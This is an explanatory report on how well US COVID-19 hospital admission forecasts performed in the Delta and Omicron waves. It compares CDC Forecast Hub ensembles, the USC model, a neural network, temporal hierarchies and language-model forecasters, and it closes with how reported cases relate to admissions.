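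### National forecasts and outcomes

That winter, the Hub's weekly reports included national admissions forecasts only up to 14 days ahead, following September's cut to the forecast horizon. CDC still published a range for admissions 25 days ahead, using the longer forecasts that the Hub kept for research.

CDC called its forecast ranges "likely" without giving a probability, but they were evidently 95% intervals. For deaths in the week ending 12 March, Becker's Hospital Review's *3 COVID-19 forecasts to know this week* reported a CDC range of 6,300 to 13,200, which matches the 95% interval in COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2022).

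| Submitted | Target day | Days ahead | 95% interval | Average in the target week | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December | 10 January | 14 | 8,700–20,800 | 21,509 | Near the top or just above it |
| 3 January | 28 January | 25 | 24,700–53,700 | 17,319 | Far below |
| 17 January | 11 February | 25 | 9,600–36,900 | 9,523 | At the bottom edge |
| 14 February | 11 March | 25 | 900–11,600 | 2,494 | Inside, near the bottom |

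The interval for 10 January comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021). When teams submitted their forecasts, the latest weekly average was 9,071, so the upper limit allowed for admissions to more than double in two weeks. Admissions did more than double, and the outcome was very close to the upper limit, since the target day was a Monday between weeks that averaged 19,768 and 21,509.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Omicron will peak in most states by mid-February* reported the range for 11 February. The average for that week was slightly below it when first released, but a typical 1% revision would have moved the average just inside.

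By mid-February admissions were falling steadily, and the forecast intervals had become very wide again. The interval for 11 March had an upper end 13 times its lower end, and it contained the White House average for that week, 2,494. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 14-day interval for 28 February, 2,000 to 11,000, almost certainly contained its outcome too, because admissions were then falling from 9,523 to 2,494.

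### The forecast of 3 January

The forecast for 28 January was far too high. Its lower limit of 24,700 was higher than admissions on any day of the wave, so daily noise cannot explain the miss. Daily admissions that week averaged 30% below the lower limit.

CDC had warned that the forecasts might not fully account for Omicron's rapid spread or for changes in reporting over the holidays. It had also advised against relying on even the ensemble to decide whether or when trends would change rapidly. Both warnings appear in a copy of CDC's forecast page published with an article by Yong (2022), a journalist at *The Atlantic*. The forecasts turned out to be too high, although a reader could easily have taken the warning about Omicron to mean that admissions might be even higher. Yong wrote that by the end of the month COVID-19 would be sending "at least 24,700" Americans to hospital every day,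 treating the lower end of an uncertain forecast as a minimum.

The component models predicted that growth would slow. Admissions had just risen 63% in a week on the figures then available, whereas the interval implied average growth of 13% to 37% a week until 28 January. But growth stopped within ten days, an outcome to which the ensemble had given almost no probability. The January interval began at 1.7 times the level of admissions at the time, whereas the lower limits of the August forecasts in the Delta wave were close to the level at the time and so allowed for an immediate halt.

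The small number of models may have contributed. CDC's ensemble drew on seven modelling groups on 3 January and 14 in mid-February. With so few forecasts, the median depends heavily on which teams take part.

For a hospital that followed the national trend, the range meant that admissions would rise by 25% to 172% from their level in the week of 3–9 January. Instead, they fell by 12%. Some preparation was still worthwhile, because the number of patients in hospital starts to fall later than admissions do. The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital rose from 127,963 on 9 January to 134,359 on 23 January, and Yong reported that staff infections had left many hospitals short of workers.

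### Recognizing the peak

CDC's summaries of the ensemble forecasts did not mark the country as likely to see a decrease in admissions until 24 January, 12 days after the peak. CDC marked a location as likely to see an increase when the ensemble gave at least a 75% probability that admissions in the last week of the forecast would exceed their recent median. On 10 January, two days before the peak, CDC (2022) still marked the country as likely to see an increase. A week later it described the national trend as stable or uncertain.

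The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible* gave totals from the forecast of 10 January. They ranged from 528,509 to 1,017,725 admissions between that day and 4 February. The White House averages imply about 480,000, below even the low total. (The article's range for 4 February alone, 38,534 to 47,964, does not fit its own totals and is probably a misreading of CDC's file.)

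Part of the delay was unavoidable. When teams submitted forecasts on 17 January, admissions had still risen in the latest complete week, so weekly admissions alone did not show a fall. States were also at different stages. On 24 January, CDC marked admissions as likely to decrease in Florida, California and Illinois and likely to increase in Idaho, and gave no direction for Alabama. Three weeks earlier, the ensemble had projected that Florida's admissions would more than double by the end of January, to over 4,000 a day.

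### Scores across the whole wave

The national ranges are only a handful of forecasts, most of which extended past the Hub's recommended horizon. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, scoring forecasts of each state's admissions 14 days ahead. Nine models submitted forecasts in all 13 weeks from 29 November to 21 February. The table shows their average WIS over those weeks and their scores for one target day, 3 January, which teams had to forecast by 20 December.

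| Model | WIS, whole wave | Relative to baseline | WIS, 3 January only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 67 | 0.72 | 129 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 70 | 0.75 | 159 |
| CU-select | 81 | 0.87 | 133 |
| Weighted ensemble | 87 | 0.94 | 169 |
| Baseline | 93 | 1.00 | 170 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 110 | 1.18 | 164 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 112 | 1.20 | 102 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 116 | 1.25 | 169 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 155 | 1.67 | 91 |

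The equal-weight ensemble scored 25% better than the baseline over the wave. The only model ahead of it, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, was another team's ensemble of Hub models. Of the five individual models, only Columbia University's CU-select beat the baseline. A health department that picked one individual model in November and kept using it would probably have done worse than one that assumed no change.

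The ensemble lost nearly all of its advantage over the baseline as admissions rose. Its forecasts for 3 January, made two weeks earlier, scored only 6% better than the baseline's. National admissions rose from about 7,800 to 19,581 a day in those two weeks, and most models missed much of the increase.

USC-SI_kJalpha, from the University of Southern California, had the best score for 3 January but the worst over the whole wave. Its average score over the other 12 weeks works out at about 160, compared with 63 for the ensemble. Gerding and colleagues found that WIS was generally highest just after the wave's peak, so the model probably did worst then. Judging models by 3 January alone would be another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because it would favour those that tend to forecast high.

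### How a model can catch the rise and miss the peak

Two simple forecasting rules can reproduce this pattern. One assumes that admissions will keep growing at last week's rate for another two weeks, and the other assumes that they will stay at their latest level. The table shows both rules applied to the White House averages.

| Latest week | Outcome two weeks later | Forecast if growth continues | Error | Forecast of no change | Error |
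|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 December | 19,768 | 12,300 | −7,500 | 9,100 | −10,700 |
| 27 December–2 January | 21,509 | 40,300 | +18,800 | 14,900 | −6,600 |
| 3–9 January | 19,963 | 34,700 | +14,800 | 19,800 | −200 |
| 10–16 January | 17,319 | 25,500 | +8,100 | 21,500 | +4,200 |
| 17–23 January | 13,236 | 17,200 | +4,000 | 20,000 | +6,700 |
| 24–30 January | 9,523 | 13,000 | +3,500 | 17,300 | +7,800 |

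Each rule is more accurate in three of the six cases. The growth rule does better on the way up and on the way down, but its average error is about 9,500 admissions a day, compared with 6,000 for the flat forecast. Its average is higher because growth compounds, which makes its errors around the peak very large.

The USC model is much more sophisticated than the growth rule. Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, explains how it calculates new infections:

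$$\Delta I(t) = \frac{S(t)}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,\big[I(t-(i-1)J) - I(t-iJ)\big]$$

Here $I(t)$ is the total number of people infected by day $t$, $S(t)$ is the number still susceptible, and $N$ is the population. The square brackets contain the infections from each recent period of $J$ days, and $\beta_i$ measures how much each period contributes to new infections. Growth slows as $S(t)/N$ falls, so the model can produce a peak. It models admissions as a result of cases reported over the preceding weeks.

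Two features may have helped the model forecast the rise. Srivastava fits the $\beta_i$ with a regression that gives recent days the most weight, so the model adapts quickly when growth speeds up. He also splits infections by variant and estimates how much faster the new one is growing. Suppose Delta causes a steady 900 infections a day, while Omicron causes 100 a day and doubles every three days. The total has risen only 5% in the past three days, from 950 to 1,000. Extending that trend for 12 days gives about 1,230 infections a day, whereas forecasting the variants separately gives 2,500.

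The likely weakness is in $S(t)$, which nobody observes directly. Estimating it requires knowing what share of infections have been reported as cases. Srivastava notes that this share often can't be estimated reliably, even in simple models, and his forecasts assumed that it would stay constant. Early in the pandemic, the assumed share had no effect on the accuracy of his short-term forecasts, presumably because almost everyone was still susceptible whatever the reporting rate. After two years of infections, it could change when the forecast peak would come.

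For example, suppose reported cases in a state add up to 10% of its population, and each infected person is currently infecting 1.4 others. One modeller assumes that half of infections are reported, and another assumes that a quarter are. Both can match the current growth exactly by adjusting $\beta_i$. The table shows what each would forecast once another 5% of the population has tested positive, ignoring vaccination and reinfection.

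| | Half of infections reported | A quarter reported |
|---|---|---|
| Still susceptible now | 80% | 60% |
| Still susceptible later | 70% | 40% |
| People infected by each case now | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| People infected by each case later | 1.23 | 0.93 |

The epidemic is still growing in one forecast and already shrinking in the other. The number of reported cases per admission was also changing during Omicron, which added error to any admissions forecast based on cases.

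In early 2022, Srivastava changed this part of the model to estimate infections from the amount of virus in wastewater, because estimates from antibody surveys arrived only every two or three months and reinfections had become too common to ignore. The new version allowed the reporting rate to vary in the past but still held it at its latest value for the future. The system also produced its forecasts automatically, with no human check, and Srivastava acknowledges that odd values in the data sometimes led to unusual forecasts.

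### Why early data say little about the peak

A forecaster who knew the reporting rate would still face a harder problem, because waves of very different sizes can begin in almost the same way. A standard curve for a single wave is

$$A(t) = \frac{4Px}{(1+x)^2}, \qquad x = e^{-r(t-t_p)},$$

where $A(t)$ is daily admissions, $P$ their peak, $t_p$ the day of the peak and $r$ the early growth rate. Well before the peak, $x$ is large and the formula is close to $4P\,e^{r(t-t_p)}$, which is plain exponential growth. Doubling the peak and delaying it by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged. The table compares two such waves, both of which initially double about once a week.

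| Week | Wave with a peak of 20,000 | Wave with a peak of 40,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,212 | 1,231 | 2% |
| 2 | 2,351 | 2,424 | 3% |
| 3 | 4,429 | 4,702 | 6% |
| 4 | 7,901 | 8,858 | 12% |
| 5 | 12,800 | 15,802 | 23% |
| 6 | 17,778 | 25,600 | 44% |
| 7 | 20,000 | 35,556 | 78% |
| 8 | 17,778 | 40,000 | 125% |

In week 3 the waves differ by only 6%, which is too little to detect in data where the value for a single Sunday, 19 December 2021, was 10% below its weekly average. But a four-week forecast made in week 3 should be 20,000 for one wave and about 35,600 for the other, so its interval needs to be wide enough to include both. By week 5 the gap is much easier to see, but the smaller wave is then only two weeks from its peak.

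Behaviour adds uncertainty that data on past infections cannot remove. If each infected person infects 1.2 others and people cut their contacts by a fifth, that number drops to 0.96 and infections begin to fall without any change in immunity. CDC cautioned that the component models made different assumptions about social distancing and that these might not reflect recent changes in behaviour.

Forecasting roughly when Omicron would peak was easier than forecasting how high the peak would be. Becker's Hospital Review's *Omicron surge may peak in January, models predict* (2022) described longer-range projections based on assumed values for the variant's severity and ability to spread. Most of the models correctly put the peak before the end of January, but projections of total admissions between 19 December and 12 March ranged from 391,000 to 2.04 million. The White House figures imply a total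 of about one million.

### Deciding where to send supplies

Forecasts that get the overall level wrong can still be useful if they show which states will have the greatest need. Gerding and colleagues designed their allocation score to measure this. They imagine an official dividing a fixed stock of a medical resource among the states using one model's forecasts. The score is the unmet need that a better division of the same stock would have avoided.

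The official first chooses amounts that give every state the same forecast probability of having enough. If the probabilities differed, moving a unit to the state with the greater risk of a shortage would reduce the expected unmet need. With a stock of $K$ units, $x_i$ sent to state $i$ and an actual need of $y_i$, the score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,y_i-x_i)\;-\;\max\Big(0,\,\sum_i y_i-K\Big).$$

The first part is the total unmet need. The second is the shortage that would have remained even with perfect knowledge.

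In the paper's two-location example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, an official has 1,000 treatment courses to divide between two states. The forecasts are exponential distributions, so the best division is in proportion to each state's average forecast need.

| | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast need | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Courses sent | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Actual need | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
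| Unmet need | 0 | 200 | 200 |

State A has 100 spare courses, while State B is 200 short. Even with perfect knowledge, 100 patients would have gone without a course, so the score is 200 − 100 = 100. With a stock of 500, the official would send 100 courses to State A and 400 to State B. That would leave 600 patients untreated, but every course would be used, so the score would be zero. The location of forecast errors matters most when the stock is close to the total need.

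If both forecasts were twice as high, their WIS would change, but the official would divide the stock the same way and get the same allocation score, which depends on the states' relative needs.

Gerding and colleagues set the stock at 15,000 units, which was enough before and after the Omicron wave but not at its peak, and assumed that each admission required one unit. Over the 13 weeks, the equal-weight ensemble had an average score of 389, where lower is better. Sharing the stock in proportion to population scored 464, so using the ensemble instead would have avoided 75 more units of unmet need in an average week. The weighted ensemble scored 483 and the baseline 594. No individual model beat sharing by population; the closest was CU-select at 502, and USC-SI_kJalpha was last at 1,473.

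The results for 3 January show that the allocation score and WIS can differ widely. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS that day but one of the worst allocation scores, 1,358, because allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but it had the best allocation score, 669, because it got the proportions between states roughly right. The ensemble scored 873 and allocating by population scored 865, so the ensemble offered no advantage over population shares at the steepest part of the rise.

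The ensemble's lead over the whole wave is modest evidence that it could have helped officials distribute supplies. That evidence comes from a single wave and a hypothetical stock of supplies, and the score leaves out fairness and transport costs. Gerding and colleagues also had to reconstruct full probability distributions from the 23 quantiles, and they note that the teams did not know anyone would score their forecasts this way. Teams that had known might have put more effort into predicting differences between states, which WIS does not directly reward.

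## Later models tested on the Delta and Omicron weeks

Gerding and colleagues found no individual Hub model that beat the equal-weight ensemble over the whole Omicron wave. Researchers have since tested newer models on the Delta and Omicron weeks to see whether they could have beaten the ensemble. In these retrospective tests, each model receives only data from before the forecast date, but its designers already know how the waves ended.

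In the most detailed published test, Wang and colleagues made 28-day forecasts for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., on 15 Mondays during Delta (21 June to 27 September 2021) and 10 during Omicron (6 December 2021 to 7 February 2022). They compared their neural network with the Hub's baseline and its equal-weight and weighted ensembles.

### A neural network that uses other states' admissions

The model uses two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues run one on the past 7 days and the other on the past 28, and training determines how much weight the shorter record gets. The inputs for each state and day are reported cases, hospital admissions, and a measure of admissions in socially connected states. All are per capita, so that large states don't dominate the training.

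The third input uses Facebook friendships as a stand-in for travel and contact between states. Facebook's connectedness index $SC_{i,j}$ is the number of friendships between states $i$ and $j$, divided by the product of their numbers of users. The input for state $i$ on day $t$ is

$$\text{SPH}_{i,t} = \sum_{j} h_{j,t}\,\frac{SC_{i,j}}{\sum_{k} SC_{i,k}},$$

where $h_{j,t}$ is the number of admissions per 10,000 people in state $j$. Suppose a state has links to only two others, with index values in the ratio 3 to 2, and those states have 0.5 and 1.0 admissions per 10,000 people. The input is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7. If the second state's rate doubles, it rises to 1.1, which may signal a coming rise before local admissions change.

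For each forecast date, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on up to 15 months of earlier data. They held back three states, those with the lowest, median and highest admission rates, and stopped training when the forecasts for those states stopped improving. The networks produce all 23 quantiles directly. In training, the penalty for a forecast $\hat{y}$ of quantile $q$ is

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ is higher,}\\ (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if it is lower.}\end{cases}$$

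At the 0.9 quantile, a forecast that is 10 too low gets a penalty of 9, and one that is 10 too high gets a penalty of 1. This difference pushes the forecast up until about one outcome in ten exceeds it. Twice the average penalty across the 23 quantile levels equals WIS, so the networks trained on the same measure that Wang and colleagues later used to score them.

The published forecast is the median of 15 networks' predictions for each day and quantile. Some of these networks specialize in one part of the four weeks:

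| Length of forecast | Networks trained | Predictions for any one day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (four successive weeks) | 16 | 4 |
| 14 days (two successive fortnights) | 14 | 7 |
| 28 days | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 15 |

The mixture combines networks with short forecasts, which can specialize in a few days, and networks with long forecasts, which keep the whole path consistent. In the Omicron wave, its average error was about six admissions a day lower than that of 15 networks that each forecast all 28 days. But in the Delta wave, its average error jumped from 37 to 48 admissions between days 14 and 15, when 11 of the 15 predictions start coming from different networks.

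### Scores in the two waves

The table shows average WIS and relative WIS over all 28 days.

| Model | WIS, Delta | Relative WIS, Delta | WIS, Omicron | Relative WIS, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 29.26 | 0.77 | 45.18 | 0.51 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 32.96 | 0.87 | 71.26 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 38.01 | 1.00 | 89.14 | 1.00 |
| Weighted ensemble | 48.12 | 1.27 | 90.91 | 1.02 |

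The equal-weight ensemble's WIS more than doubled from the Delta wave to the Omicron wave, but the baseline's rose even more, so the ensemble improved relative to the baseline. Much of the increase in WIS came from the larger size of the epidemic. The ensemble's average percentage error rose only from 34% to 41%, while the baseline's rose from 42% to 61%.

The ensemble's relative WIS at 14 days ahead during Omicron was 0.78 in this test, similar to the 0.75 that Gerding and colleagues found over a slightly longer period.

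The network's lead depended on the horizon, particularly in Delta:

| Days ahead | Network, Delta | Equal-weight ensemble, Delta | Baseline, Delta | Network, Omicron | Equal-weight ensemble, Omicron | Baseline, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 36.8 | 49.6 |
| 14 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 88.4 |
| 21 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 100.2 | 123.6 |
| 28 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 82.5 | 126.6 | 150.5 |

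Wang and colleagues describe the network as marginally better than the ensemble in the third and fourth weeks of the Delta forecasts, but in their daily scores it was slightly worse from day 22 to day 27. In the Omicron forecasts, it was much better at every horizon.

The ensemble's advantage over the baseline shrank at longer horizons in both waves. Its relative WIS rose from 0.84 at 7 days to 0.94 at 28 days in Delta, and from 0.74 to 0.84 in Omicron.

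### Where the network did better

Splitting WIS into interval width, underprediction and overprediction shows that the network won for different reasons in the two waves.

| Model | Width, Delta | Under, Delta | Over, Delta | Width, Omicron | Under, Omicron | Over, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.88 | 13.63 | 8.75 | 10.51 | 24.42 | 10.26 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 12.77 | 11.36 | 8.82 | 18.91 | 24.08 | 28.80 |
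| Baseline | 17.42 | 12.29 | 8.30 | 25.92 | 33.75 | 35.77 |
| Weighted ensemble | 16.64 | 9.27 | 22.22 | 19.96 | 27.10 | 44.42 |

The labels appear to have their ordinary meaning, with "over" for forecasts that were too high, although the formula in the paper's appendix reverses them. The baseline's Omicron figures add up to 95.44, not the published total of 89.14. Using 95.44 would lower the ensemble's relative WIS to about 0.75.

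In the Delta weeks, the network's advantage over the ensemble came entirely from narrower intervals. Its underprediction penalty was higher than the ensemble's, and its overprediction penalty was nearly the same. In the Omicron weeks, about 70% of its advantage came from less overprediction and the rest from narrower intervals.

The network had the lowest average error on seven of the ten Omicron dates. The ensemble did better on 13 and 20 December, just before and during the early rise, and on 7 February. The network was therefore much better at predicting the end of the surge, but no better at predicting its start. On 3 January, when the Hub's national forecast went badly wrong, the network also predicted too many admissions at the peak, but it correctly predicted that they would then fall.

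The network's 95% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes, compared with 68.6% for the equal-weight ensemble and 70.2% for the weighted one. Wang and colleagues report these figures for "the evaluation period", but the figures may come from a single date. One week's forecasts cover 1,428 outcomes (51 places times 28 days), and the three published percentages match 1,288, 980 and 1,003 out of 1,428 to two decimal places. Such a match would rarely happen by chance if the figures covered ten or more weeks. A single date near the peak could also explain why the ensemble's coverage looks so low.

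### How one more input undid the gain

Wang and colleagues also tested which inputs helped, using the ten Omicron dates. The table shows average error in admissions per state per day.

| Model | Average error | Error at 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Network with connected states' admissions | 65.70 | 118 |
| Network without them | 78.67 | 142 |
| Network with connected states' admissions and cases | 127.25 | 243 |
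| Equal-weight ensemble | 108.08 | 187 |
| Baseline | 132.28 | 222 |

Adding admissions in connected states lowered the error by 16%, but the network would have beaten the ensemble even without them. Adding a matching measure of reported cases in those states nearly doubled the error. The version with cases did worse than the baseline at 28 days.

The cases input did little harm at first and helped slightly in some early weeks. Accuracy then fell sharply around the peak and stayed low during the decline. The likely reason is that reported cases per admission rose, by the paper's count, from about 13 in Delta to 29 in Omicron. A network that had learned the earlier ratio would predict too many admissions from a given number of cases. But the winning version still used each state's own cases, and the paper doesn't report a version without them, so it is unclear how much those helped or hurt.

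The result also depends on choices that would have been hard to make at the time. In early December 2021, a team would have had no Omicron results showing that data on cases in other states would make its forecasts worse. If it had included those data, its network would have performed worse than the equal-weight ensemble.

### Smoothed admissions

Wang and colleagues scored every forecast against a seven-day average of admissions because daily reports dip at weekends and jump afterwards. This made the comparison uneven, since they had trained their network to predict that average, while the Hub's teams had to forecast the daily counts.

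Scoring daily forecasts against a seven-day average penalizes even a perfect forecast. If a state admits 100 patients each weekday and 80 each weekend day, the seven-day average is always 94.3. A forecast that gets every day right would be scored as off by 8.2 admissions on average, while a flat forecast of 94.3 would get a perfect score.

The ensemble's scores show traces of this effect. For Delta forecasts 12, 13 and 14 days ahead, which fall on a Saturday, Sunday and Monday, its overprediction penalty was 7.0, 7.1 and 9.8, while the network's rose evenly from 7.0 to 7.5 to 7.9. The ensemble's penalty jumps on Monday in every week of its Delta forecasts.

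Smoothing also makes the first few days easier to forecast. If each average covers the latest seven days, six of the daily counts in tomorrow's average are already known. In one-day-ahead forecasts during Delta, the network's average error was 5 admissions, against 15 for both the ensemble and the baseline. A fairer baseline would have repeated the latest seven-day average instead of the latest daily count, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

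The one-day results give a rough idea of how much smoothing could matter. In Delta, the network led by 9.8 admissions one day ahead but by only 6.0 on average over the full 28 days, so smoothing could explain most of its lead. In Omicron, it led by 8.8 one day ahead and by 42.4 on average, so smoothing can explain only a small part of that lead.

### What hindsight adds

Wang and colleagues do not say which version of the data they used. They say the network trained on data up to each forecast date that was available before the Hub's deadline, but this leaves unclear whether the numbers included later corrections. Corrections probably made little difference for admissions, since most of those figures never changed after their first release.

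A more serious problem is that the researchers knew the results while they were choosing the model's design. For example, they tried adding Google searches for COVID-19 symptoms, which improved forecasts slightly during the rise but made them worse at the peak and afterwards. They left the searches out partly because the benefit appeared in only some of the evaluation weeks, so the weeks used to test the model also influenced its design.

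Choosing among many designs in this way can produce an apparent improvement by luck alone. If 20 designs are all as good as the ensemble, but chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10%, the best will appear about 19% better on average. The same thing happens across a field, because successful models are more likely to be published. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found about 22,000 publications on COVID-19 modelling.

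Luck could affect these results more than the number of forecasts suggests. Ten dates, 51 places and 28 days give 14,280 scores for Omicron, but they all come from one wave, so a model that happened to predict an early peak would do well on thousands of them at once.

The network's Omicron result could still reflect real skill, because its WIS was 37% lower than the ensemble's, a large difference that was consistent across horizons. The team submitted forecasts from its network to the Hub during parts of the pandemic. Scores for those forecasts would be stronger evidence, but the paper reports scores only for the later reruns.

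### Temporal hierarchies

Shandross, Ray and colleagues (2025), from the University of Massachusetts group that helped build the Hub's ensembles, dealt with several of these problems in a second retrospective test, *Forecasting COVID-19 with Temporal Hierarchies and Ensemble Methods*. They used archived versions of the data, and they chose their models on one period and tested them on another.

Their method, temporal hierarchical forecasting (THieF), forecasts the same admissions at several time scales. It adds up daily admissions into weekly and longer totals and forecasts each series separately with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. Daily data respond quickly to change but are noisy, while weekly totals hide the weekend dips. The separate forecasts usually disagree, so a final step adjusts them until the days add up to the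 totals. It chooses daily values that minimize

$$\sum_j \frac{(\hat{y}_j-\tilde{y}_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is an original forecast, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its adjusted value, and $\sigma_j^2$ measures how large the errors in that series usually are. Less reliable forecasts therefore move further.

For example, suppose the daily forecasts for two days are 100 and 110, but a separate forecast for their total is 240. The daily forecasts add up to 210, which is 30 less than the forecast total. If all three forecasts are equally reliable, each moves by 10, which gives 110 and 120 for the two days and 230 for the total.

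The most successful version combined daily, one-week, two-week, three-week and six-week series. It also forecast the fourth root of admissions, which keeps large counts from dominating, and then converted the results back. On this scale, 10,000 admissions become 10 and 20,000 become 11.9.

Shandross and colleagues compared 27 candidate models on forecasts for December 2020 to October 2021, which included Delta. They then tested eight of them on forecasts for November 2021 to early October 2022, which included Omicron and the smaller BA.4/BA.5 wave. Only these later waves test the models independently, because the Delta weeks were part of the data used for selection. In the last 17 weeks of the selection period, which cover most of Delta, the six-week version had a relative WIS of 0.78. The published Delta scores do not include the Hub's ensemble.

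The table shows average WIS across the states in the Omicron test, with Columbia University's CU-select for comparison.

| Weeks ahead | Equal-weight ensemble | THieF, six-week version | CU-select | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 87.3 |

Over the whole test period, THieF did slightly worse than the baseline one week ahead and better at longer horizons, but it did not match the ensemble at any horizon. Its relative WIS was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the ensemble. THieF was at a small disadvantage because its forecasts were made on Sundays and sometimes had to reach two days further ahead than the Hub's. Near the peak of Omicron, however, THieF and CU-select were among the best models at four weeks ahead, while the ensemble was among the worst. Like the neural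 network, they improved on the ensemble most where it predicted too much further growth.

The ensemble's 95% intervals also look much better in this test. During Omicron they contained 92% of outcomes one week ahead and 87% four weeks ahead, compared with the 69% that Wang and colleagues report. This test covered a longer Omicron period that included quieter weeks, and it used daily counts, which the Hub's intervals were designed to cover.

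A model that does best in the selection period can do poorly in a separate test period. For national admissions, the best of the 27 candidates in the selection period was a simple average of four ARIMA-type models, with a relative WIS of 0.87. In the test period, it ranked 12th of 14 models, and its relative WIS of 1.06 was worse than the baseline. If the study had stopped in October 2021, this average could have looked like a clear improvement.

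### A language model with variant data

Neither the network nor THieF receives direct information about new variants. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PandemicLLM, which adds this information by treating forecasting as reasoning about text. According to the review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), it combines data on each state's characteristics, past epidemic figures, public health policies and genetic surveillance of the virus. The system turns these data into written prompts, and Du and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the prompts and the hospitalization trends that followed.

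Variant data could help most at the start of a surge, when the new variant's growth doesn't yet show in total infections. A written prompt can also include facts that are hard to put into an equation, such as a new policy.

PandemicLLM forecasts a trend category one and three weeks ahead instead of a number of admissions. Its designers trained three versions on successively larger datasets and tested each without retraining. Particle.news' *PandemicLLM Harnesses AI to Transform Epidemic Forecasting* reports that the test covered 19 months across US states and that the model outperformed CDC-endorsed tools in volatile periods. Because the test lasted much longer than either surge, its average results are weak evidence of how the model performed during Delta or Omicron alone.

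*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system and reports figures comparing it with the ensemble. The system forecasts weekly hospitalization trends across five periods dominated by different variants. It combines a language model, trained on an initial period and then left unchanged, with a memory of its past forecasts and their outcomes. For each new forecast, it retrieves similar past cases and rules drawn from earlier errors, and adds them to the prompt.

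| System | Trends classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 62.9% |
| Same language model without memory | 56.1% |
| CDC ensemble | 32.5% |

With the memory, the system also recovered from a change of variant in two weeks instead of five. During Omicron, a five-week recovery would have lasted through the entire turn from rapid growth to decline.

The gap between the language model and the ensemble is hard to interpret because the Hub's teams forecast numbers rather than categories. The ensemble's measured accuracy can depend on how its quantiles are converted into a category. Suppose an ensemble gives a 10% chance of a fall, 35% of stability, 30% of a moderate rise and 25% of a steep rise. Its median is a moderate rise, but its most likely category is stability. Choosing the category from the median would therefore lower its expected accuracy, even if the probabilities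 were right.

Trend accuracy also leaves out information that hospitals need. Two forecasts of a steep rise get the same credit even if one implies 20 more patients and the other 200. The quantiles from Wang and colleagues' network and THieF would distinguish the two.

Language models also introduce a new source of hindsight through their training text. The test by Lu and colleagues follows the order of events, so the memory never contains outcomes from after the forecast date. But a general-purpose language model may already have been trained on news reports and research papers about the waves it is supposed to forecast. If that text was written after January 2022, it may include when Omicron peaked. Forecasting a future wave would avoid this problem.

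## How well case counts predict hospital admissions

Many admissions models, including the USC model and Wang and colleagues' network, use reported cases as an input because people usually test positive before they become ill enough for hospital. But cases led admissions by only a few days, and the number of reported cases per admission doubled between the Delta and Omicron waves.

### A simple model of cases and admissions

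In the simplest model, admissions are a fixed share of the cases reported some days earlier:

$$H(t) = p\,C(t-L)$$

Here $H(t)$ is the number of admissions on day $t$, $C(t-L)$ is the number of cases reported $L$ days earlier, and $p$ is the share of reported cases that lead to an admission. If $p$ is 5% and $L$ is seven days, 2,000 cases reported on 1 March lead to 100 admissions on 8 March. A hospital would have a week's warning without forecasting anything. But on 1 March, to predict admissions for 29 March, it would need the case count for 22 March, which is three weeks away.

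The lag between reported cases and hospital admissions is often shorter than a week. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) cites average delays from first symptoms to admission of 4.6 days in the UK and 5.7 days in Belgium. Part of that time passes before the patient's test result enters the public count.

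The share $p$ depends on reporting as well as on the disease:

$$p = \frac{s}{a}$$

where $s$ is the share of infections that lead to an admission and $a$ is the share that become reported cases. Suppose 1% of infected people enter hospital and half of all infections appear in the case count. Then $p$ is 2%, or 50 reported cases per admission. If reporting drops to a quarter of infections, $p$ doubles to 4% and there are only 25 reported cases per admission, although the disease is no more severe.

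### What changes the share and the lag

*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses five reasons why the relationship between cases and admissions can shift. The table shows the likely direction of each effect.

| Change | Reported cases per admission | Lag from case to admission |
|---|---|---|
| More home tests that nobody reports | Fall | Little direct effect |
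| More immunity | Rise | Uncertain |
| A less severe variant | Rise | Uncertain |
| Longer reporting delays | Fall until reports catch up | Shorter |
| More incidental infections | Fall | Shorter |

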